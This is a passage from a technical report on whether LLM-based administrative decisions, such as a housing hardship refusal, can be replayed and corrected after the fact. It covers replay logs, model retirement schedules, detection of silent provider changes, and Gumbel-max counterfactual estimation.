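The same mechanism lets a user branch off from an old run, which the paper calls forking. If a run has 200 steps and the user changes something at step 150, the earlier replies come from the log and the model runs only from step 150 on. In the paper's example, an agent producing a report on three invented companies makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeated runs produce identical logs. But all the replies in the example come from stored files, so the model never runs.

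Replaying a run in which several agents work at once requires more than their stored replies. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) adds the task, the starting state, the configuration, the dependencies between steps, and the order in which the steps happened. Without the order, a replay could use the right replies in another valid sequence and end in a different state.

### Why a corrected input empties the log

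Suppose the housing office's agent had looked up the income itself in March. The table follows a rerun with the corrected figure.

| Step | March run | Corrected rerun | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model reads the letter and asks for the income | Same request | The log |
| 2 | The register returns 2,900 | 2,090 | The correction |
| 3 | The model reads the letter and 2,900, and asks for the rent | The request contains 2,090 | A new model call |
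| 4 | The register returns 1,045 | Same question, if the model asks it | The log |
| 5 | The model reads everything and returns "hardship not shown" | The request contains 2,090 | A new model call |

At step 3 the hash no longer matches because the request contains a different number. The log has no reply to that request, and a stored reply to a different request can't be used in its place. Every later step has the same problem if the agent sends the whole conversation each time, as many do.

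In symbols, let *H*ᵢ be the text the model reads at its *i*-th call, *r*ᵢ its reply, and *t*ᵢ the tool result that follows. Then

*H*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ

where the plus signs mean that the program adds text to the end. If a correction changes *t*ⱼ, the texts up to *H*ⱼ stay the same and all later ones differ. Of *n* model calls, the log can answer the first *j*, and the model has to answer the other *n* − *j* afresh. Here *n* = 3 and *j* = 1, so two of the three calls need the March model. After the provider retires it, the log can't supply the corrected finding.

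An office can design its pipeline to need fewer new calls after a correction. If one call assessed the letter alone and another combined that assessment with the income, correcting the income would leave the first call's hash unchanged, and the office could reuse that call's logged response at any time.

New calls also reintroduce random variation. If each call has a 5% chance of giving a different reply than usual, at least one of eight calls will do so in 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% of reruns, even if the correction is irrelevant.

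Tools cause another difficulty. After reading an income of 2,090 euros, the model may look up the applicant's savings, which it never did in March. The log has no result for that query, and today's register would return the December balance. Khatchadourian points out that a list of saved tool answers is therefore not enough, and that the test needs a rule for unmatched queries. The best rule for the office is to have the tool return the balance as of 3 March. That requires databases that keep old values, including values nobody used at the time.

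### What two recording systems can rerun

NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder for agents, has a mocked mode that reruns a program with stored model replies. In its evaluation, this mode made no live model calls in any of 10 test scenarios, but only 2 of 10 workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the version under test could not supply recorded tool answers. Seyedkazemi Ardebili added that ability for some kinds of tool by the October 2026 release but hasn't repeated the evaluation.

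By default, a mocked replay now stops if the program makes a call with no recorded reply or if a recorded reply remains unused at the end. If a tool is not in the record, NovaFabric checks whether the call could change anything outside the program, such as by sending a letter, and runs it only if the user has permitted that kind of call. Without this check, testing the housing office's refusal could send the applicant a second refusal letter.

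The "intervention" mode, which substitutes changed values, would fail in the housing example. A replaced model reply reaches the program as it runs again, but a replaced tool answer changes only the new record. If the office replaced the register's 2,900 with 2,090, the model would never read the corrected figure. The "exact" mode, which only checks eligibility, requires a seed on every model call. Anthropic doesn't offer one, so no run on its models can qualify.

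Across the ten scenarios, NovaFabric captured 65% of everything it should have recorded, including every expected model call and every call to tools connected through MCP, a common standard for such connections. If the recorder fails, the agent continues by default, which keeps the office working but can leave a decision without a full record. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but whoever holds the key could have signed a false one.

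Another system, QuantHarness, has a perfect replay score. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) built it to develop trading strategies with language models, and describe it in *Reliable Before Profitable*. A model called the Judge reviews each strategy and proposes whether to accept it, and a conventional program checks the evidence before acting on the proposal. The researchers gave another language model, acting as auditor, three versions of each of 44 records of past runs.

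| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without the organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The replay reran the strategy's validation and its test on past market data, but it took the Judge's proposal from storage. In this report's terms, it replayed the program and played back the model's judgment. The score of 44 out of 44 doesn't measure whether the Judge would make the same proposal again, and a correction to the evidence the Judge had read would leave the stored proposal out of date.

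The zeros may also partly reflect the auditor's limited number of lookups. The unorganised files contained all the evidence, and a person with an afternoon to search them might have found more. The result still supports linking the parts of a decision record when the office makes the decision, especially if somebody will later have to check hundreds of records.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for analysing safety hazards that stores a manifest with the tool version, model, seed and hashes of the inputs. Its call log keeps only hashes of the prompts and replies unless the user asks for the full text. This protects personal data, but it would be a poor choice for an office that has to explain refusals, since nobody could read the old replies.

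### Reasoning that never reaches the record

Many models generate reasoning before they answer, but their providers don't always return it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning that led to an answer and showed ChatGPT users a separate summary written afterwards.

Suzuki's assessment record leaves out the model's reasoning, and NovaFabric records only what passes between the agent and the systems around it. The reasoning can be most of what a model writes. In Suzuki's tests of hosted models, 185,000 of the 218,000 tokens that GPT-6 Luna generated through OpenAI's interface on the first day were reasoning. The share was 90% through Azure. The provider reported these token counts, but they don't help anyone follow or repeat the reasoning.

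An office should save any reasoning or summary it receives and note which it is. Even the full text would have limited value as an explanation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* treats a model's stated reasons as a claim to test, because they can misstate which inputs mattered. Without the full text, an investigator can restart an agent between two calls but not halfway through its reasoning. If the model misread the income in the second paragraph of its hidden reasoning, the record would contain only the answer that followed.

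### Whether a complete record is enough

Some researchers consider exact repetition unnecessary. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that an organisation should let a model's output vary and control the point at which an output takes effect. Before the run it decides which properties of a result matter. Two results *y* and *y′* are then equivalent if those properties are the same:

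*y* ≡ *y′* if and only if π(*y*) = π(*y′*)

Here π selects the properties that matter, so for the housing office it might keep the finding and ignore the wording of the reason. A check with conditions fixed in advance then accepts or rejects the result. The organisation stores the starting state, the steps the model took, the check's conditions and outcome, the accepted result and the configuration. According to Mandl and colleagues, an auditor can use this record to reconstruct why a result took effect without running the model again.

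Their example is a payment program that must reject invalid bank account numbers. Two differently written versions of the code pass all the tests, so either may go into use. The check rejects a third version because it adds a software library that isn't on the approved list. They acknowledge that if no test covers account numbers in lower-case letters, two approved versions may treat the same customer differently.

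This approach suits software better than hardship cases, because a test can establish whether code rejects an invalid number, but no such test exists for a letter. Mandl and colleagues note that if checking a result is as hard as producing it, the check comes down to human judgment. In the housing office, that judgment is the official's signature, and the official saw the same wrong income as the model. A complete record would accurately show how the office came to accept a finding based on 2,900 euros, but not what the finding would have been with 2,090 euros.

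Suzuki argues for being able to regenerate results, because a stored output can't show that the system still produces it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* similarly ranks evidence from rerunning a system above the organisation's internal records, as an auditor would. In the studies it reviews, researchers record the agent's own reasoning most often and reruns on identical inputs least often.

Stored records last longer than the ability to regenerate outputs. Under European rules, manufacturers must keep the technical documentation of implantable devices for at least 15 years, and a GPU model may be hard to find by then. Suzuki accepts that only the stored outputs remain once the hardware is unavailable. The remedy is to archive the weights, drivers and software with the records. After moving to new hardware, the organisation can rerun the old cases and list those that changed. This is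 best done while the old machine still works, so that someone can investigate a changed case on both machines.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A good record is enough for an auditor who asks what the office decided in March and who approved it, and exact repetition adds little. An applicant who asks whether the wrong income caused the refusal needs a system that can still process the correct one. We therefore think an office should at least keep a good record of every decision, and should pay for regeneration where people are likely to dispute the facts, though regeneration isn't available with a hosted model.

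## How long hosted models stay available and unchanged

An office that uses a hosted model can rerun a decision only until the provider retires the snapshot it used, and the rerun is useful only if that snapshot still behaves as it did on the day of the decision. Retirement dates are public, so anyone can work out how long snapshots last. Changes in behaviour are harder to establish because they happen on the provider's servers.

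### From release to retirement

The table gives the time from the date in a snapshot's name to its retirement, using the lists that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

| Snapshot | Retirement | Months since the date in the name | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | 61 days |
| claude-sonnet-4-20250514 | 15 June 2026 | 13 | 62 days |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 61 days |
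| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 183 days |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 21 | 92 days |
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | 20 April 2026 | 25 | 60 days |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 | 92 days |

Among the Claude models Anthropic has already retired, those with a 2025 date in their name lasted 12 to 14 months, and those with a 2024 date lasted 12 to 25 months. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) covers a wider sample of 22 retirements at three providers. The median lifetime was about 16 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years.

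Suppose an office uses a snapshot for all *L* months that the snapshot is available and makes decisions at a steady rate. If people contest each decision *a* months after it is made, the office can still rerun a share of (*L* − *a*) / *L*. The table applies this to six months (the AI Act's minimum for logs), nine months (the housing appeal) and 25 months (the US retention period for consumer credit files).

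| Lifetime of the snapshot | Contested after 6 months | After 9 months | After 25 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 14 months | 57% | 36% | 0% |
| 16 months | 63% | 44% | 0% |
| 29 months | 79% | 69% | 14% |

The housing office's snapshot was five months old on 3 March and had almost nine months left. With Claude 3 Haiku, the office would have had 48 days left.

Anthropic also publishes a date before which it won't retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, that date is 1 September 2027. An office that picks a newly released model can therefore plan on about a year of availability.

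### Notice periods

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case, according to *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which compares the documents of six providers and hosts. Mistral, a French provider, also gave three months' notice for one model when its policy promised six.

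Google states no minimum availability period for stable versions. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. The companies' promises about stability and notice are in documentation that they can edit at any time.

Providers retire models mainly to save computing capacity. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. In an email copied to its customer forum under the title *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gives reliability and simpler model selection as the reasons for its 2026 shutdowns.

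The notice period is the last chance to replay decisions. In the 61 days before Sonnet 4.5 retired, the housing office could have settled every open complaint about a wrong figure and measured how often the model's answers changed when it was given the same input again. It couldn't have helped applicants whose records contained errors nobody had found yet.

Many users switch models only after the old one has shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 3,933 changes to public code on the code-sharing site GitHub that appeared to move a program off a retired model. Two reviewers checked a sample and found that only 62% were genuine, so Kim adjusted the estimates. About 82% of the moves came after the shutdown, and the median move came 39 days after. The share of late moves was 89% for Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI interface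 with a year's notice. Public code includes many side projects, so a public office may well do better.

In 8% of the genuine moves, the program had hidden the failure. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. If the housing office's program filled in "not shown" whenever it got no usable answer, it would refuse every applicant from the day its model was retired, and the log might look normal.

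### Other routes and redirected names

The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude service that Google manages. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it, and kept a Cohere model 11 months longer than Cohere did.

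So on 4 December the housing office should check whether another route still offers Sonnet 4.5. The weights there are probably the same, but Suzuki's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that the servers and filters may differ. The office would therefore have to replay the March request there before running the corrected one.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 11 months before the shutdown date for programs that call the model directly (OpenAI, 2026). Abraham and Bucknall also found that no provider with a chat application disclosed which snapshot the application used. Officials who paste letters into a chat window therefore leave the weakest records of which model they used.

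A retired model name may also continue to work but return answers from a different model. For an office replaying a decision, this is worse than an error message. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and has sent requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October. According to Facchini, Google disclosed this in its list of changes but not in the model's responses. DeepSeek's model name deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months.

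### What a fixed identifier guarantees

Anthropic keeps only the weights fixed for a given model identifier. It tells customers that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is a change in the surrounding infrastructure, such as the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. According to Facchini, OpenAI also warns that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect outputs.

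Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, then came back with the same weights and a new safety filter. An office rerunning a decision from early June would send its request through a filter that did not exist when it made the decision.

Infrastructure faults can also make a hosted model's answers worse, as three bugs intermittently did to Claude's in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, blamed the bugs alone and denied ever reducing quality because of demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the company runs Claude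 on three hardware platforms, which makes such faults harder to avoid.

Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice a problem with its models' output. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it was still adding to its list of affected models on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

If an office made a decision with Claude that August, a replay in October could fail to reproduce it even if the record contained the right identifier, prompt and settings, because Anthropic had since repaired the servers. The office could not tell whether a bug had affected its request. It would be sensible to save the provider's incident reports with the decision records, because a report covering the right dates may be the only available explanation for a failed replay.

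### Testing one snapshot a year apart

Facchini tested whether a model snapshot behaves the same a year later. On 14 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, Facchini gave gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 a startup pitch and a founder's profile, and asked it whether to invest and how much. The profiles varied only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. Each run had 5,400 requests, and the stored prompts were byte-identical across the two runs.

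In 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities an average of 16,950 euros more than other founders. A year later the gap was 12,966 euros, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects found a difference between the years (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect passed a stricter test that accounts for the small number of names in the study. A third run five weeks later showed no detectable change from the second, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

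The model chose to invest in every case in both years, and only the amounts changed.

Claude Fable 5.1's results changed faster. The advantage it gave elite founders was 36,709 euros in September 2026 and about 34,000 euros larger in October, under the same identifier and settings. Facchini cannot determine from outside whether a provider changed the servers or the model. The 2025 run did not store the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage records no longer went back that far, so Facchini had to rely on the code that sent the requests to identify the model.

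### Detecting changes from outside

Several methods test whether a hosted model has changed by comparing samples of its outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. It collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, or from one source at two times, and measures how far the sets differ.

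*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies this test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One service's answers to mathematics and science questions, supposedly from GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, differed statistically from those of the official models. Passing the test does not prove that a service runs the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

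Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use more information from each answer. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. The method works as follows:

1. A program sends the single letter "x" every hour and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. It averages each token's log probability over 24 requests, and again over the next 24.
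3. It computes *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens.
4. It flags a change if *S* is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that service.

In tests on deliberately altered models, the related statistical test reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024. Model equality testing detected removal reliably only when half the weights were gone. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

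Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If all endpoints changed at that rate throughout the year, about half would change at least once in the nine months between the housing decision and the appeal (1 − *e*^(−0.86 × 0.75) ≈ 0.48). None of the endpoints was Anthropic's. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but their true rate could be as high as about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (95% upper bound).

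That seems to conflict with Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, but the monitoring ended in December 2025, covered only the first token after an "x", and used a deliberately high threshold. It would have missed a later or smaller change. There is also no independent record of which suspected changes were real. Two of the hosts replied that they could not share details, and two others did not answer.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares whole answers by meaning. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. On a server the researchers controlled, the method detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a coarser number format at the next hourly check. A change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

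Leshin and colleagues then followed one open-weight model, Kimi K2, across several hosts in November 2025. It was completely stable at Moonshot, its developer, but nearly every check at DeepInfra found a change. In December the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

All of these methods need a sample from before the change, so an office that starts monitoring only when an appeal arrives can't use them to detect earlier changes. The housing office could have saved the log probabilities for a few fixed requests each week or, if its provider didn't return them, repeated answers to the same requests. With a sample from March, it could have tested in November whether the snapshot had changed.

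### Proving which model ran

A customer normally has only the provider's word for which model answered. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers and found that none lets an outsider verify that the model answering is the one in its published safety documents. zkLLM offers a stronger check by letting a provider prove cryptographically that an output came from particular weights without revealing them, but Chauvin and colleagues note that a proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. TOPLOC, which uses a special kind of hash, needs much less computation. Both methods need the provider's cooperation. A proof stored in March would help the office show which weights had produced the finding, but it would not restore access to those weights after the provider retired the model.

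### When a successor makes the decision

Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Sonnet 4.5. If the housing office sends it the corrected request, the result is a new decision by a different model, and nobody seems to have published how often the two models disagree. If the March request set the temperature to 0, the office could not resend it unchanged, because newer Claude models reject that setting.

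The closest measurements used open-weight models hosted by the company Groq. Siddiqui had four of these models approve or decline the same 50 cases, three times each at temperature 0. Ku and Siddiqui later paired the answers according to Groq's advice on which model should replace which.

| Old model | Recommended replacement | Decisions that changed | Approvals, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b | 19 of 50 (38%) | 23 and 6 |
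| Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | 32 of 50 (64%) | 49 and 17 |

Little of this is due to chance, since repeating a request changed the decision in only 4 of 200 combinations of model and case. But the old and new models come from different developers, and the new ones were allowed longer answers and some reasoning. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the 38% runs from 26% to 52%. The 64% is weak evidence about replacements in general, because the old model had approved all but one case, so a replacement could approve at most one more.

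Almost all the changes were from approval to refusal. An applicant whose case went to one of these successor models would have faced a stricter model, regardless of the correction's effect.

Some successors are less strict than the models they replace. In Facchini's study, DeepSeek's model invested in 59% of cases in 2025 and its successor in 74% a year later, so at least 15% of decisions differed. Three other successors, from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, invested in at least 97% of cases, as their predecessors had, so few of their decisions can have changed.

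Because the results differ this much, an office has to measure the effect on its own cases. It can do this cheaply during the notice period, when both models are available, by sending both the same stored letters and listing the ones where their outputs differ. Kim found that only 4.5% of the code changes mentioned any evaluation or regression test.

### Keeping a model runnable

OpenAI says customers may in some cases be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, which is computing power reserved for one customer. It publishes no prices or terms and refers customers to its sales team. This might be worthwhile for a large insurer, but probably not for a housing office with a few appeals a month, especially as the office would have to arrange it before knowing who will appeal.

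In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so a rerun on Sonnet 4.5 remains physically possible. But the promise doesn't give customers access, and it covers only the weights. A faithful replay would also need the March versions of the router, classifiers and sampling logic.

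Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat application and, by request, through its API. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic chose this model for its character and its popularity with users and researchers, and is not committing to do the same for others. An office that had used Opus 3 for a disputed decision could apply for access, but there is no such offer for Sonnet 4.5, which the housing office used.

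Open-weight models give the office more control only if it keeps its own copy of the weights. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models on other companies' servers. Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026, nine months after the model's release. The office could download the weights after such a removal, but it might not know how the host had run them. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the number format it used for each model.

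One host, Replicate, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An office that stored the hash in March could request the same version in December, as long as Replicate was still in business and had not changed this policy.

The most dependable option is for the office to run the model itself and archive everything needed to run it again. A model with 31 billion weights takes 62 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The archive should also include the rest of the configuration, and a few dozen test requests with their original outputs and log probabilities for checking whether a restored system still gives the same answers.

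The evidence for such archives covers days rather than years, since Suzuki's matching run on a second machine came 11 days after the first run. An office could check its archive once a year by restoring it on a rented machine and running the test requests. This would also show early whether that GPU is becoming hard to rent.

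## Testing whether a corrected input would have changed the decision

If the housing office had run the corrected request in November and got "hardship shown", chance could still explain the change, because hosted models often answer identical requests differently. Either the March refusal or the November finding may have been an unusual result for its input.

To separate the error from the luck, the office has to state its question precisely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question:

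- Association: how often did the model return "not shown" for applicants with 2,900 euros on file?
- Intervention: how often does the model return "not shown" for this letter if the office sends 2,090 euros?
- Counterfactual: the model returned "not shown" for this applicant on 3 March. What would it have returned then, had the figure been 2,090?

The applicant wants to know whether the original decision would have been different if the input had been correct, which is a counterfactual question. An ordinary rerun draws new random numbers, so it answers the intervention question of what the model would decide if it were given the corrected input afresh. To answer the counterfactual question with Pearl's three-step method, the office infers the chance factors behind the original output, changes the input, and runs the model again with the same chance factors. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual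 Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, compare counterfactual questions to medical malpractice cases, where a claimant must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's mistake.

### The Gumbel-max method

The Gumbel-max method separates the model's probabilities from the random numbers that the software uses to pick a token:

token = argmax over *v* of (log *p*ᵥ + *g*ᵥ)

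Here *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*, and *g*ᵥ is random noise that the software draws separately for each token. "Argmax" means that the software picks the token with the highest total. To get *g*ᵥ, the software draws a number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log *u*), which follows a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the software picks each token *v* with probability exactly *p*ᵥ.

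Oberst and Sontag introduced the method for medical treatment decisions. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) later applied it independently to language models.

Suppose the office's model returns "not shown" with probability 0.7 for an income of 2,900 euros and 0.4 for 2,090 euros. We treat each finding as a single token to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives the totals for two possible sets of noise.

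| Noise ("not shown", "shown") | Totals at 2,900 euros | Finding | Totals at 2,090 euros | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50 | −0.16, −0.70 | Not shown | −0.72, −0.01 | Shown |
| 1.00, 0.30 | 0.64, −0.90 | Not shown | 0.08, −0.21 | Not shown |

Both sets of noise produce the March refusal, but with the correct income, the first would have led to a grant and the second to a refusal. Nobody knows which set the software drew in March, so the office has to work out how common each kind of noise is.

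Only the difference *d* between the two noise values matters. The model returns "not shown" at 2,900 euros if *d* is above log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, and at 2,090 euros if *d* is above log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The refusal becomes a grant if *d* lies between these limits, which happens with probability 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Since the model did refuse, the office divides by the probability of a refusal:

(0.6 − 0.3) / 0.7 ≈ 0.43

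There is a 43% chance that the wrong income caused this refusal, while a new run with the right income has a 60% chance of ending in a grant.

Suppose 100 applicants have equivalent letters with the same income error, and the model refuses 70 of them. If it had read the right income with the same noise, 30 of those 70 would have got the grant, so an applicant who was refused can put the probability that the error caused the refusal at 30/70, or 0.43. If the office now gives each of the 70 a new run with the right income, 42 get the grant. The office can use that rate, 0.6, as an estimate of how often its March system grants such a letter when the income is right. The rate is higher than 0.43 because it includes the benefit of a second try, since 21 of the 70 would have got the grant on a new run even with the wrong income.

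### Saving the noise or inferring it

An office that runs its own model can save the noise. Chatzi and colleagues store the random number generator's state at each token, which takes 16 whole numbers in PyTorch, and regenerate the noise from it later. Reusing only the seed did not work for them because they restarted the model partway through an answer, so the random numbers no longer lined up with the tokens. The housing office would change the prompt and start the answer over, so the seed should be enough if its software draws new noise for each token of the answer.

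*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern serving programs, including vLLM, already pick tokens by the Gumbel-max method, so the office's software probably does too. If the office saved the seed and used a server that gives repeatable results, one rerun on the corrected input would show whether the decision would have changed, and the office would no longer need the 0.43.

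Most programs multiply the noise by the temperature, so the noise has no effect at temperature 0. Any variation then comes from rounding, which depends on the other requests on the server. Keeping the same chance factors would require recreating those requests, which the Gumbel-max method can't do.

If nobody saved the noise, the office can infer it from the answer. Ravfogel and colleagues do this for each token of the original text:

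1. They draw a total for the token that the model actually picked, from the distribution that the highest total always follows.
2. They draw a total for every other token, with that number as an upper limit.
3. They subtract each token's log probability from its total, which leaves the noise.

Many sets of noise fit the same answer, so the office would repeat this, say, 1,000 times and run the corrected request with each set. In the example, about 430 of the runs would return "shown".

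*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) uses inferred noise to write improved versions of students' essays that stay close to the originals. The method multiplies the noise by a number, β, and a higher β keeps more of the original text. An office needs to leave β at 1, because a higher value would preserve the March refusal more often than the real sampler would have.

### Several noise models fit the same data

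If the office doesn't know how the software picked its tokens, it can't find out by running the model more times. Repeated runs show that the model refuses 70% of the time on one income and 40% on the other, but not which refusals would have happened together, because all three noise models in this table produce exactly those rates.

| Noise model | Refused on both incomes | Refused only on 2,900 | Refused only on 2,090 | Granted on both | Chance that the error caused the refusal |
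|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings agree as often as possible (Gumbel-max) | 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Findings are unrelated | 28% | 42% | 12% | 18% | 0.60 |
| Findings disagree as often as possible | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0.86 |

The last row looks perverse, since 30% of applicants would lose a grant because their income turned out to be lower. Ruling this out requires assuming that the correction never turns a grant into a refusal, which statisticians call monotonicity. Oberst and Sontag generalise this assumption to more than two outcomes. In their version, an outcome changes only if another outcome has become relatively more likely, and the Gumbel-max method always satisfies this. They acknowledge that no data can test the assumption.

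Ravfogel and colleagues also argue for Gumbel noise on the grounds that, if a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to every token's score and picks the highest, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities when there are more than two tokens. But samplers can work in other ways. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, show that with two outcomes the Gumbel-max method keeps the original result as often as any method could, which is why it gives the lowest figure in the table. With three or more outcomes it may not, so the lower limit is less clear for a system that can also return "cannot determine".

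Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the limits that hold whatever the noise model. Let *a* be the refusal rate on the wrong input and *b* the rate on the right one. If nothing else affects both the error and the outcome, the probability that the error caused a given refusal lies between

(*a* − *b*) / *a* and min(*a*, 1 − *b*) / *a*

with 0 as the lower limit if *b* is larger than *a*. The condition is plausible here, because the clerk's typing mistake had nothing to do with the letter. These limits can be far apart or close together:

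| Refusal rate on the wrong income | Refusal rate on the right income | Chance that the error caused the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 to 0.11 |

So the noise model hardly matters when the correction changes the rate from one extreme to the other, but it matters a lot for letters on which the model's decision varies between runs under both the original and the corrected income. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such limits by using what is known about the causal structure. The housing office would benefit most from knowing how the provider's software picks tokens.

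### Long answers and hidden probabilities

The calculation above treats the finding as one token. If the model reasons at length before giving its finding, the corrected income can change an early word, which can then change the rest of the text. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and kept the same random noise. The new story followed the old one for several sentences, but the endings differ. Lyra ends up alone, having lost everyone she loved, while Maeve is reunited with a lost lover.

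Across 4,000 shorter tests, answers generated with the same noise stayed closer to the original than answers generated with new noise. But if the corrected reasoning is one token longer than the original, the finding is generated with noise that belonged to a different token in March. The saved noise then provides little information about the decisive word, and the result is close to that of an ordinary new run.

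Keeping the noise for each token can also preserve an option's number instead of its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which a player meets a bear and the model picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual game the animal is a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The token-level method makes "2" more likely again, although the cautious choice now has a different number. The paper instead proposes labelling each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and reasoning about the labels. This needs only samples of the model's answers, so it suits hosted models, but someone has to choose the labels. For the housing office, the two findings are the obvious labels.

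For an agent that looks up its own data, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the Gumbel-max method to include randomness in the agent's environment. If the housing agent reads from a register that still holds its 3 March values, the register adds no randomness.

A customer of a hosted model can't use the token-level method. Inferring the noise requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step, but services that return probabilities give them only for the few most likely tokens. Many models also produce reasoning text that the customer never receives. Even if the office knew the noise, it could not make the provider's software use it.

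The office doesn't need to repeat requests if the model returns its finding straight away and the service reports the probabilities of both options. It can then read off 0.7 and 0.4 from one request each and calculate the range from 0.43 to 0.86.

### Many runs on both incomes

Otherwise the office has to estimate the two rates by sending each request many times, since two single answers can differ by chance alone.

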